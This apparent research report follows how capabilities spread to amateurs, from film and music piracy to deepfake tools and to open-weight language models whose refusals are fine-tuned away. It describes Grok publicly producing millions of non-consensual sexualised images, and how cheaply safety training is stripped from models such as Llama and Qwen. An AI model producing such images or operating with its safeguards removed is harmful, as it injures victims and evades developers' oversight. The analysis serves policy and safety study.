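Even an unscrambled film was slow to send. A single-layer DVD holds 4.7 gigabytes, which would take nearly eight days to download on a 56 kbit/s modem. By around 2000, better video compression could reduce a film to about 700 megabytes, but downloading that still took 28 hours by modem, compared with an hour and a half at 1 Mbit/s. Home connections also usually sent data much more slowly than they received it, so one person's computer could not supply many others.

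BitTorrent, which the programmer Bram Cohen released in July 2001, solved that last problem by splitting a file into pieces. People still downloading a film send each other the pieces they already have, so a popular film has more sources. Mass sharing of films followed in about 2003 or 2004, as broadband spread. No good count of users exists to fix the date, but Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2016), in *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited*, treat the autumn of 2002 as too early for video downloads. On these dates, the format's protection was broken about three years after its release, and sharing became common about four years after that.

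### Lawsuits and legal alternatives

With no central service left to close, the American record industry sued users. It began with 261 people in September 2003 and had taken action against more than 30,000 by the end of 2008, when it said it would stop bringing such cases in bulk. File sharers averaged about 5 million from 2002 to 2006, according to Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's figures, so the yearly risk of a lawsuit was roughly one in 800. The number of US users doubled between January 2004 and January 2006. The lawsuits may have slowed this growth, but they clearly didn't reverse it.

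Prosecutors were slow to pursue the groups that supplied the music, even though these were a much smaller target. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Sentenced In Federal Internet Music Piracy Crackdown* (2006) announced the first sentences from one investigation of groups that leaked albums before release, including 15 months in prison for one member. Rabid Neurosis, one such group, leaked its last album in January 2007 after more than ten years of activity. A grand jury did not indict four of its alleged leading members until September 2009, according to the Department of Justice's *Four Members of Alleged Internet Music Piracy Group Charged with Copyright Infringement*. TorrentFreak's *Jury Clears Members of Notorious Music Piracy Group* reports that a jury acquitted two members in March 2010.

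Legal music services gave users less reason to copy songs. Apple opened its music store in 2003, and the streaming service Spotify followed in Europe in 2008 and in the US in 2011. Spotify users could find almost any song faster than on a file-sharing network, either for a monthly fee or for free with advertisements. This kind of remedy works only if most users want something a legitimate business can sell them.

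It is hard to tell from total traffic how much streaming reduced piracy. Using figures from the network company Cisco, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf calculate that the volume of file sharing grew by more than 40% between 2008 and 2014, or about 6% a year. But one 700-megabyte film takes up as much space as 180 songs, so music piracy could have collapsed while total volume grew. Record sales had stabilised by 2016, which is consistent with streaming having brought paying customers back but doesn't prove it.

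### How much the record industry lost

The number of CDs shipped in the US fell by 25% between 2000 and 2005, to 705 million a year, and the industry blamed file sharing. Economists have had trouble testing this because people both buy and download popular albums more than others. Downloads and sales can therefore rise together even if every download prevents a sale.

In their 2007 study, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf used German school holidays as a source of changes in American downloading that were unrelated to how much Americans wanted the music. During the holidays, students at home in Germany made more files available to Americans. The study compared downloads recorded by two servers in late 2002 with weekly sales of 680 albums. The effect of downloading on sales was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even their least precise estimates ruled out a loss of more than 24.1 million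 albums a year, which was 3% of sales and less than a third of the fall in sales in 2002.

Liebowitz (2016), in *Why the Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf Article on File Sharing Is Not Credible*, objected that the holidays added less than 0.2% to the files Americans could get, far too little to affect how much they downloaded. He also noted that Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf had never released their download data. They replied that he had left out many German students, and that Germans made up 13.5% of users in their data, close to the 12.6% that a monitoring company had found on KaZaA. This is a good answer on the number of Germans, but nobody else can check the main result without the download data.

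Other studies found larger losses. A survey of US college students by Rafael Rob and Joel Waldfogel found that five downloaded albums replaced the sale of one CD, although downloads of the biggest hits replaced none. In their 2016 review, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf note that studies tracking actual downloads tend to find little or no loss, while surveys find much more. One reason may be that surveys miss differences between downloaders and other people. Students with plenty of time and little money, for example, would buy few CDs anyway. The review cites work by Seung-Hyun Hong in which file sharing appeared to explain the whole fall in sales when users were simply compared with non-users, but only 20% of it once Hong allowed for changes in who was online.

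The review defends its writers' own work, but it also gives a plausible alternative cause for the decline. Sales had been unusually high in the 1990s, partly because people were replacing their old records with CDs, and sales had fallen by a similar proportion around 1980, when vinyl declined. An earlier review, *File-Sharing and Copyright* (Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf, 2009), concluded from many studies that piracy could explain perhaps a fifth of the decline. Annual CD shipments fell by 235 million between 2000 and 2005, so piracy's share would be 47 million, whereas someone who trusted the simple comparisons would attribute the whole fall to piracy.

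## Deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic picture, video or recording of a real person that a neural network has altered or invented. In January 2018, about two months after the first pornographic deepfakes appeared on Reddit, anyone with a gaming PC could download a free program and make their own. People had long made fake nudes by hand in Photoshop, so the demand already existed. Unlike Napster, a face-swapping program also didn't need other users to be useful.

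### Swapping faces

The early programs used an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from the list. To swap faces, a user trains one encoder on pictures of two people and a separate decoder for each person. The encoder learns to record what varies in both sets of pictures, such as expression, lighting and the angle of the head, while each decoder learns to draw one person's features. When the program encodes a film frame of the first person and rebuilds it with the second person's decoder, the second person appears with the first person's expression.

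Training a deepfake model required hundreds of pictures of each face and several hours on a gaming graphics card, or days on an ordinary processor. Suitable cards were probably on sale by 2012, when researchers in Toronto used two of them to train an image recogniser that easily beat its rivals. Based on hardware alone, the feasibility date is therefore about 2012.

The methods took another five years to develop. In June 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues described generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fake pictures and a second is trained to detect them, so that both improve. In 2016 a system called Face2Face transferred one person's expressions to a video of someone else in real time. In July 2017 researchers at the University of Washington presented a fake video of Barack Obama whose lips matched a separate recording of his voice. By then Google and others were giving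 away software for building neural networks.

Around November 2017, a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos edited to show the faces of famous actresses. He told the news site Motherboard that he was just a programmer with an interest in machine learning and had used free software. In January 2018 another user released FakeApp, a free Windows program that let people make such videos without coding. Reddit banned the deepfakes forum on 7 February, when it had about 90,000 members, but copies of FakeApp continued to circulate. The security company Deeptrace later examined websites devoted to deepfake pornography, the earliest of which was registered in February 2018.

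### From hundreds of pictures to one

FakeApp still took patience and needed a large collection of pictures, so its victims were mostly famous people. DeepNude, a desktop program released in June 2019, turned one photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in about 30 seconds. Its developer had already trained it on thousands of nude photographs, so users didn't have to train anything. He withdrew it within days, after press coverage brought more visitors than his server could handle, but other people already had copies, as had happened with Gnutella. Deeptrace, by then renamed Sensity, reported that by July 2020 users of an undressing bot on the messaging service Telegram had publicly shared fake nudes of about 100,000 women.

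Text-to-image models then made the technique far more flexible. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from pictures, guided by written descriptions. It can then start from pure noise and produce a new picture of whatever the user describes. Stability AI published the weights of one such model, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022. Training it had taken about $600,000 worth of rented chip time, but it was free to download and ran on a gaming graphics card.

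The model could draw only faces that were common in its training data. Hobbyists soon overcame this limit with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power. A layer of a neural network is largely a grid of weights, *W*. If the grid has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers. LoRA keeps *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin grids, *BA*, where *B* might have 1,000 rows and 8 columns and *A* 8 rows and 1,000 columns. The user trains only those 16,000 numbers and shares them as a small file that adds one person's likeness to the model.

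*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that some people had made model files for generating deepfakes from as few as 20 pictures of a person. According to one tutorial, this could be done in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, the amount in top gaming cards. Others could download a finished file.

Nobody could withdraw the base model either. In November 2022 Stability AI released a second version, having filtered most explicit pictures out of its training data, but users could keep using earlier versions. One of these, version 1.5, still had more than 3 million downloads a month when Hawkins and colleagues did their study.

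Phone apps and websites removed the need for a good computer. In September 2023 police in the Spanish town of Almendralejo were investigating fake nudes of more than 20 girls, some as young as 11, which local boys had made with an app. By December 2026 an undressing service required only an email address and an ordinary portrait, and the first few pictures were free (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*).

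| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| About 2012 | Gaming cards fast enough for face-swapping | |
| June 2014 | Generative adversarial networks | About 2 years |
| July 2017 | Fake Obama video | 3 years 1 month |
| About November 2017 | First deepfakes on Reddit | 4 months |
| January 2018 | FakeApp, a free desktop program | 2 months |
| June 2019 | DeepNude, which needed one photograph | 1 year 5 months |
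| August 2022 | Open release of Stable Diffusion | 3 years 2 months |
| November 2022 | First downloadable likenesses on Civitai, a model-sharing site | 3 months |
| September 2023 | Schoolboys using a phone app | 10 months |
| December 2025 | Grok, a chatbot, undressing people on X | 2 years 3 months |

Face-swapping reached amateurs about two months after its first demonstration, and people without the patience for FakeApp after 19 months. The comparable figures for 512-bit RSA keys were ten and 16 years. Prices explain the difference. Factoring was at first far too expensive for a hobbyist, whereas a hobbyist made the first deepfakes on equipment that many of his readers already owned. To reach other amateurs, the program needed only a graphical interface. Most of the delay came before the demonstration, during the five years when the hardware existed but the method didn't. Nobody could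 have predicted from chip prices when the method would arrive.

### Counting images and victims

Deeptrace's *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), the first census, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online. Of these, 96% were pornographic, and the four largest deepfake pornography sites had 134 million views between them. According to SouthGATV's *The number of deepfake videos online is spiking. Most are porn*, the count dates from June and July 2019, and the previous one, in December 2018, found 7,964 videos. All the pornographic videos were of women. Some sellers charged as little as $3 a video, according to Tech Times' *Number of deepfake videos online rises 84 percent* (2019).

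Deeptrace sold software for detecting deepfakes, so it had an incentive to report a large number. But its count was probably too low in other ways, because it covered only what the company could find from English-language sources and left out still pictures and private groups. Some of the 84% growth in seven months may have come from better searching. Even with a wide margin of error, 134 million views is enough to call the harm to famous women common by mid-2019, about 18 months after FakeApp. The Telegram bot suggests it was common among ordinary women a year later.

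Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai, which had opened in November 2022, for image models that their makers had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 by the end of 2024, with 14.9 million downloads. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open-weight image model. Of the 2,083 likeness models that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% depicted women. Some of the women were not widely known, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

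Only 2,804 people had uploaded these models, and one of them uploaded 975. The models were downloaded more than 5,000 times per uploader on average, so a few people supplied many others, as Tse and colleagues describe for altered language models. The figures don't show how many pictures people made, since a user might never use a downloaded model or might make thousands of pictures with it. They also don't show how many pictures were sexual. Makers tagged only 14.5% of the models "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but they had a reason to leave such tags off because Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people.

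In May 2025 Civitai banned AI models of real people altogether, under pressure from payment companies. By July the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of these models that users had re-uploaded to another site, Hugging Face.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that traces child sexual abuse images and has them removed, began monitoring AI-made images in early 2023. Its figures for 2025 show very different growth rates depending on what is counted. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic images and videos, 14% more than the year before. The IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the number of reports containing such material, which rose from 193 to 491. Videos alone rose from 13 to 3,440, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse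 videos in 2025* (2026).

If these figures cover the same material, still pictures fell by about a third while videos increased 265-fold. Depending on the measure, the rise could accurately be reported as 14% or 26,000%. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* points out that some creators make large sets of images of the same child, so none of the figures counts victims. The 491 reports were fewer than two in every thousand that the IWF confirmed in 2025, though one charity's count of what it finds is weak evidence of how much people make and keep to themselves.

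Surveys come closer to the number of people affected. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and another in which 13% of British teenagers had experience of one. Neither figure shows how many students were victims, because many can know about the same picture. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2% said they had been victims. Even that percentage represents a very large number of people, and it leaves out anyone who never found out.

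### Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025, X users discovered that if they replied to a woman's photograph with a request to undress her, Grok's account would publicly post the altered picture.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of these images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days from a random sample of 20,000, but it included men and children and counted swimwear as well as underwear.

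These estimates are about as reliable as such counts can be, because Grok posted in public. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a separate 24-hour count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. That is about 160,000 a day, compared with the 200,000 a day implied by the estimate of 1.8 million. The Center's figure of 23,000 images of children is less certain because it rests on 101 pictures in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the Center didn't look at the prompts or original photographs or establish consent, so an unknown share of its 3 million may be pictures that people requested of themselves.

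Amateurs had been able to make pictures like these for more than six years. With Grok, they no longer had to find a tool, and they had an audience that often included the victim, who could see the result under her own photograph. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, held 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. Grok posted that many sexualised images every five or six hours, although most were milder than the forum's videos.

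Grok is a closed model, so the company running it could change its behaviour for all users at once, which Stability AI could not do with Stable Diffusion. On 8 January X let only paying users make images through Grok's account, and the number of images fell sharply. A week later it announced that the account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing, and Grok stopped fulfilling most requests for bikinis. But the new limits didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual pictures in private. Later in the year, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

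The company had done little to prepare. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and that none of the three annual risk reports X had to produce under EU law mentioned Grok.

Governments were slower than X. Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok in January. That month Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue. In October Ofcom moved on to deciding whether X had broken the law. The European Commission's investigation was still open in December. The Commission had fined X €120 million in late 2025, but that was over the site's blue check marks (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

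### Cloned voices and fraud

Voice cloning took longer to reach amateurs. In April 2017 the Canadian start-up Lyrebird showed that it could imitate a speaker from a minute of recordings. Five years and nine months later, in January 2023, ElevenLabs opened a cheap website that anyone could use. Criminals seem to have started before that website opened. In March 2019 a British energy company paid €220,000 to a caller who sounded like the head of its German parent company. The company's insurer attributed the voice to AI, though nobody published proof. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants were fakes.

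Official loss figures mostly don't separate voice-cloning fraud from other fraud. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) recorded $2.95 billion in losses to all impostors in 2024. For 2025, the FBI reported more than 22,000 complaints connected with AI and about $893 million in losses, roughly 4% of all internet crime losses. That figure also covers fake investment adverts and chatbots, and it depends on what victims noticed, so it could overstate or understate losses to voice cloning. Most frauds evidently still succeed without voice cloning.

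### Elections

Most of the demand for deepfakes was unrelated to politics, although much of the early worry was about political uses. Of the 100 most-downloaded likeness models on Civitai, 98 depicted actors, musicians, pornographic performers or internet personalities, and the other two covered groups of people.

Researchers found little evidence that deepfakes affected the 2024 elections. A team at Britain's Alan Turing Institute identified 27 AI-made items that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, but found no sign that they had changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 political deepfakes from around the world and judged that half were not meant to deceive. They argued that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. In an experiment by Soubhik Barari and colleagues, fake videos of a politician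 were no more convincing than the same false claims in text or audio.

Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording was the reason. In October 2025, a fake video showed the Irish presidential candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, and a few days later she won with 63% of the vote. The studies can rule out large effects, but a shift of half a percentage point would be very hard to detect and could decide a close election.

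A political fake has to persuade people who mostly already know how they'll vote, and opponents and journalists try to expose it at once. A sexual fake can humiliate its victim even if everyone who sees it knows it's fake. Female politicians are victims of sexual fakes too. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to deepfake pornography. Of those, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. The links include pages that advertise an undressing tool beside a member's portrait and search results for pages that no longer exist. The study found sexual imagery still online for eight members, all women.

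### How long the law took

The table measures each law from January 2018, when FakeApp gave amateurs the ability.

| Law | In force | Time since the amateur date |
|---|---|---|
| California: victims can sue | January 2020 | 2 years |
| England and Wales: crime to share a sexual deepfake | January 2024 | 6 years |
| US: crime to publish one | May 2025 | 7 years 4 months |
| England and Wales: crime to create one | February 2026 | 8 years 1 month |
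| US: platforms must remove them within 48 hours | May 2026 | 8 years 4 months |
| EU: ban on undressing tools | December 2026 | 8 years 11 months |

Both federal US rules come from the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025 (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). Platforms had a year to prepare. *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (FTC, 2026) explains that they must also remove duplicates of a picture once a victim has made a valid request. New British rules set the same 48-hour limit, according to Shultz and colleagues, while EU law still had no fixed deadline in October 2026. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to put measures against illegal intimate images in place.

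The EU went further and banned the tools. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) says the ban covers AI systems whose purpose is to make sexual images of people without their consent, and also general systems that lack reasonable measures to prevent it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban followed public anger over Grok, as Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026) reports, and took effect 11 months after the wave of images on X. Politicians could therefore get a law in less than a year once they wanted one, but for most of the nine years they weren't trying to ban the tools, even though Deeptrace had published its count in 2019.

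Enforcement adds a further delay. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still reachable from at least two EU countries on 2 December 2026, the day the ban took effect. The ten had drawn 38 million visits in October, more than 6 million from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The investigators tested each site with an AI-generated picture of a woman. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) reports that eight removed clothing, six undressed her completely for free, and the only safeguard was a checkbox confirming consent.

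A day-one audit can't show whether the ban will work, and authorities may well close some of these sites. Closures would help, because a schoolboy would find it harder to install and run a model at home than to use a site on his phone. But they wouldn't affect the copies of open-weight models that people already have, and Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover misuse of those as well.

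## Removing safeguards from open-weight models

In the earlier cases, amateurs had to wait for cheaper hardware, a new method or a convenient program. The developer of an open-weight language model pays for the training, which no amateur could afford, and then gives the model away. Removing the model's refusals often costs only a few dollars, and one person can do it and share the altered copy with everyone else. For models small enough to run at home, altered copies can now appear within a day of release.

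### Why refusals are cheap to remove

A language model gets its knowledge and skills from its main training on huge amounts of text. Developers then teach it to refuse harmful requests by rewarding refusals during a comparatively small amount of extra training. The extra training affects when the model uses its knowledge but removes little of it. Anyone with a copy of the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

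Modifying a model can take far less computing power than training it. Meta used 82,432 chip-hours to train the smallest version of LLaMA. In March 2023, a team at Stanford turned that version into a chatbot called Alpaca by running eight chips of the same kind for three hours. That is 24 chip-hours, about 1/3,400 of what Meta had used, and it cost less than $100. Removing refusals should take no more computing power than this, because the model doesn't have to learn anything new.

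A model with its safeguards removed usually works about as well as the original. EnGenious' *Qwen 3.8 Launched Friday. By Monday, It Had No Guardrails Left* (2026) gives the uploader's figures for one such model, from Alibaba's Qwen family. Refusals on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 99% to zero, while scores for general ability moved by no more than 1.3 points. Both the uploader and EnGenious, which sells AI audits, had a reason to make the change look easy and complete. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, cautions that the outcome is less certain with the largest models and that altered versions can perform measurably worse.

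### From the LLaMA leak to an automatic tool

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to approved researchers. A week later, on 3 March, someone posted them on the forum 4chan. Ten days after the leak, a university team released Alpaca, a chatbot built on LLaMA, and by the end of the month another university team had trained a better one, Vicuna, for about $300.

LLaMA had not learned to refuse requests, so the first refusals people removed were those that chatbots built on it had learned during fine-tuning. In May 2023, a hobbyist published a version of one such chatbot without the refusals. Meta gave its next model, Llama 2, extensive safety training and published the weights on 18 July. By early August, a free program for running models at home offered an uncensored version of Llama 2.

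In October 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues reported that they had cut the refusal rate of the largest Llama 2 chatbot to about 1% for less than $200. In July 2024 Dmitrii Volkov reported removing the safety training from a Llama 3 model of the same size in half an hour on one chip. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in October 2023 that a few dollars could also undo the safety training of a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, though a developer can screen or close such a service.

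Removing safeguards required some expertise until November 2025, when a free program that automated the work came into use. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted about 89 newly altered models a month on the model-sharing site Hugging Face before the program's release and 338 a month afterwards. The number of accounts that had published at least one rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Financial Times journalists used the program to strip Meta's Llama 3.3 of its safeguards in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

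People without special skill could run a ready-made altered model by August 2023, about three months after the first demonstration, but they couldn't easily alter a model themselves until November 2025, two and a half years after the demonstration. The earlier date matters more for misuse, since most users only need someone else's copy. Data from 10a Labs support this. The number of new programs built on altered models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, before the automatic tool was available, as ready-made copies became easier to install.

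### Days from release to the first altered copy

| Model | Weights released | Altered version | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 18 February 2025 | 29 days |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 August 2025 | Later in August 2025 | Under 4 weeks |
| Gemma 4 | 2026 | Same day | 90 minutes |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14 August 2026 | 15 August 2026 | 1 day |

These lags are upper limits, because someone may have shared an earlier copy that attracted no attention. They also measure slightly different things. The search company Perplexity altered DeepSeek R1 only to make it answer questions about topics the Chinese government censors. A graduate student who wanted a freer model for research made the version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, according to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base*. The 90-minute lag for Google's Gemma 4 is based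 on when the automatic tool's maker claims he had removed the safeguards.

The Qwen dates are the most useful because they cover a complete model with its refusals removed. On 16 August, two days after release, someone added a version packaged for home computers. The first altered copy had 4,285 downloads by the 17th. The hypothetical timeline at the start allowed six months between an open release and a tool for amateurs. A few days would be a better estimate if the model fits on a home computer and its refusals are the only obstacle.

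A model's size delays amateurs for longer. A model with 27.8 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in 4 bits, so it fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose weights came out on 27 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need 1,400 gigabytes at the same precision, or nearly 60 such cards. *Guardrails Under Test* calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because anyone with enough hardware could run an altered copy and sell access to it.

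Few companies seem to have offered access to uncensored models by late 2025. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found only one among the 529 models on a large service that resells access to models. But there is demand. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned its own altered model and charges 20 cents per million tokens customers send it. The model has 24 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open-weight models.

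### How much the refusals had prevented

Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to five original models and 20 models altered to remove refusals. On average, the originals complied with 19.2% of the requests and the altered models with 80.0%. Some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others five times larger, so an amateur doesn't need a large model to avoid refusals, though a small one may give worse answers.

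The original models' safeguards often failed, which reduces how much an attacker gains from an altered copy. *Guardrails Under Test* covered 27 models, two of them altered, and nearly 2,500 answers to terrorism-related requests. The altered models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, compliance was 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user made the same request but claimed to be doing research. An attacker willing to lie therefore has less need of an altered model.

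Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in a 2026 test by the non-profit SaferAI. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports a more mixed result. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get round its safeguards. But it refused none of ten exploit-development tasks that stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but more often than American ones. The two evaluations are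 compatible if GLM-5.2 refuses mainly when a request states a malicious purpose. CAISI tested only the original model, so its results show the least help that an attacker could get.

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed the safeguards from the successor, GLM-5.3, in September 2026, and that the altered model then complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 developed working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Removing refusals makes a model comply with harmful requests but does not give it the ability to carry them out.

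### Counting altered models

Published counts of altered language models on Hugging Face range from about 3,500 to more than 11,000, mainly because they measure different things. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest count, reached by starting with known uncensored models and using a neural network to find related ones. Journalists have published two newer figures, the earlier in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

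| Count by | Date or period | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | 11,598 | Includes models that never had refusals |
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | 8,608 | Entries matching keywords, including "roleplay" |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 | Originals, without 8,164 repackaged copies |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models altered by one method |
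| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models with any of three labels |

The 10a Labs figure is the best estimate of how many altered models people have made, rather than how many files are on the site. It is approximate, because an AI model sorted the entries and nobody checked its accuracy. Michigan Public's figure is the clearest evidence of growth, because the same category held only about 600 models in 2024.

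Downloads are even harder to interpret. Sokhansanj found 43.1 million for the models in his count, but a single ordinary Qwen model had 38.4 million. The site also counts another download each time someone sets up the same model on a new rented machine. Lin and colleagues list a model with more than 19 million downloads, but it is a Mistral base model that never had refusals, so its downloads are not evidence of demand for removing them. The maker of the automatic tool claims 13 million downloads for models altered with it. These figures show that altered models are easy to get and popular, but not how many people use them or for what.

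Most of the supply comes from a few accounts. The five most popular accounts in Sokhansanj's count received 60.6% of the downloads, and 10a Labs found that three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies. The models are mostly small. In the 10a Labs data, 41% had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough for a laptop but far smaller than the best open-weight models.

### Criminal use

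Criminals began selling chatbots that would not refuse harmful requests in the summer of 2023. The best known, WormGPT, was reportedly built on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier study that examined 212 malicious AI services and identified eight underlying models, some open and some closed. Sellers had found prompts that got past the closed models' safeguards. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer services that used the WormGPT name. One ran on the open-weight model Mixtral and the other on xAI's closed model Grok.

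Lin and colleagues also searched three underground forums and found 32 listings related to uncensored models, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. That is few compared with the thousands of models available. Experienced members were teaching newcomers to build their own substitutes for the paid services.

10a Labs looked at 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model, and classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious. Only nine were dedicated malware generators, and the largest group was general chatbots. The study counted published programs rather than crimes, and nobody knows how many of the programs ever harmed anyone.

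Reports on actual attacks in 2025 mostly concerned closed models. In August Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, and in November it described a Chinese state group that had used Claude against about 30 targets. The clearest case with an open model came in July, when Ukrainian officials reported malware that sent requests to a Qwen model as it ran. They linked it to Russian military intelligence. The attackers used the ordinary version, so they hadn't needed to remove any safeguards. In August the security company ESET announced it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which used gpt-oss-20b, but this turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University.

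Evidence from 2026 specifically about altered open models is thin. Michigan Public reports that a member of a cybercrime forum recommended the automatic tool to someone who wanted to make scam calls, and that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack. *Guardrails Under Test* mentions more than 30 plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI gave practical help. These involved at least 11 AI tools, so the total can't show what altered models contributed.

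Closed models probably dominate these reports partly because they were more capable, which gave skilled attackers a reason to prefer them, and partly because their developers can see what users do. Anthropic, for example, found the extortionist in its own records. Open models may therefore cause much more harm than the reports suggest. But more than three years after amateurs could first run an altered model, there is still no count of victims that would show when, if at all, the harm became widespread.

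### Filtering, tamper resistance and tests before release

Removing a model's refusals won't reveal dangerous information it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to remove material that could help with biological weapons. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required and did not visibly harm the models' other abilities. The models then withstood 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) of training on 300 million tokens, intended to teach them the missing material.

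That was a large improvement on earlier defences, but it is still a small amount of training. The models had learned from about 550 billion tokens, so the attack was only 0.05% as long. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the attack needed about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. One modern data-centre chip could do that in about nine hours, for perhaps $30. The cost of computing would therefore not stop an amateur from going further, though the difficulty of finding hundreds of millions of tokens of suitable technical text might, since that takes knowledge of the field.

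Filtering has other limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, so a search tool could undo some of the benefit. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model without such knowledge might also fail to notice a user's malicious intent. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it is unclear how precisely developers can target the filtering. Hacking knowledge would be especially difficult to filter out, because a model that writes and repairs software well has learned much of what an exploit requires.

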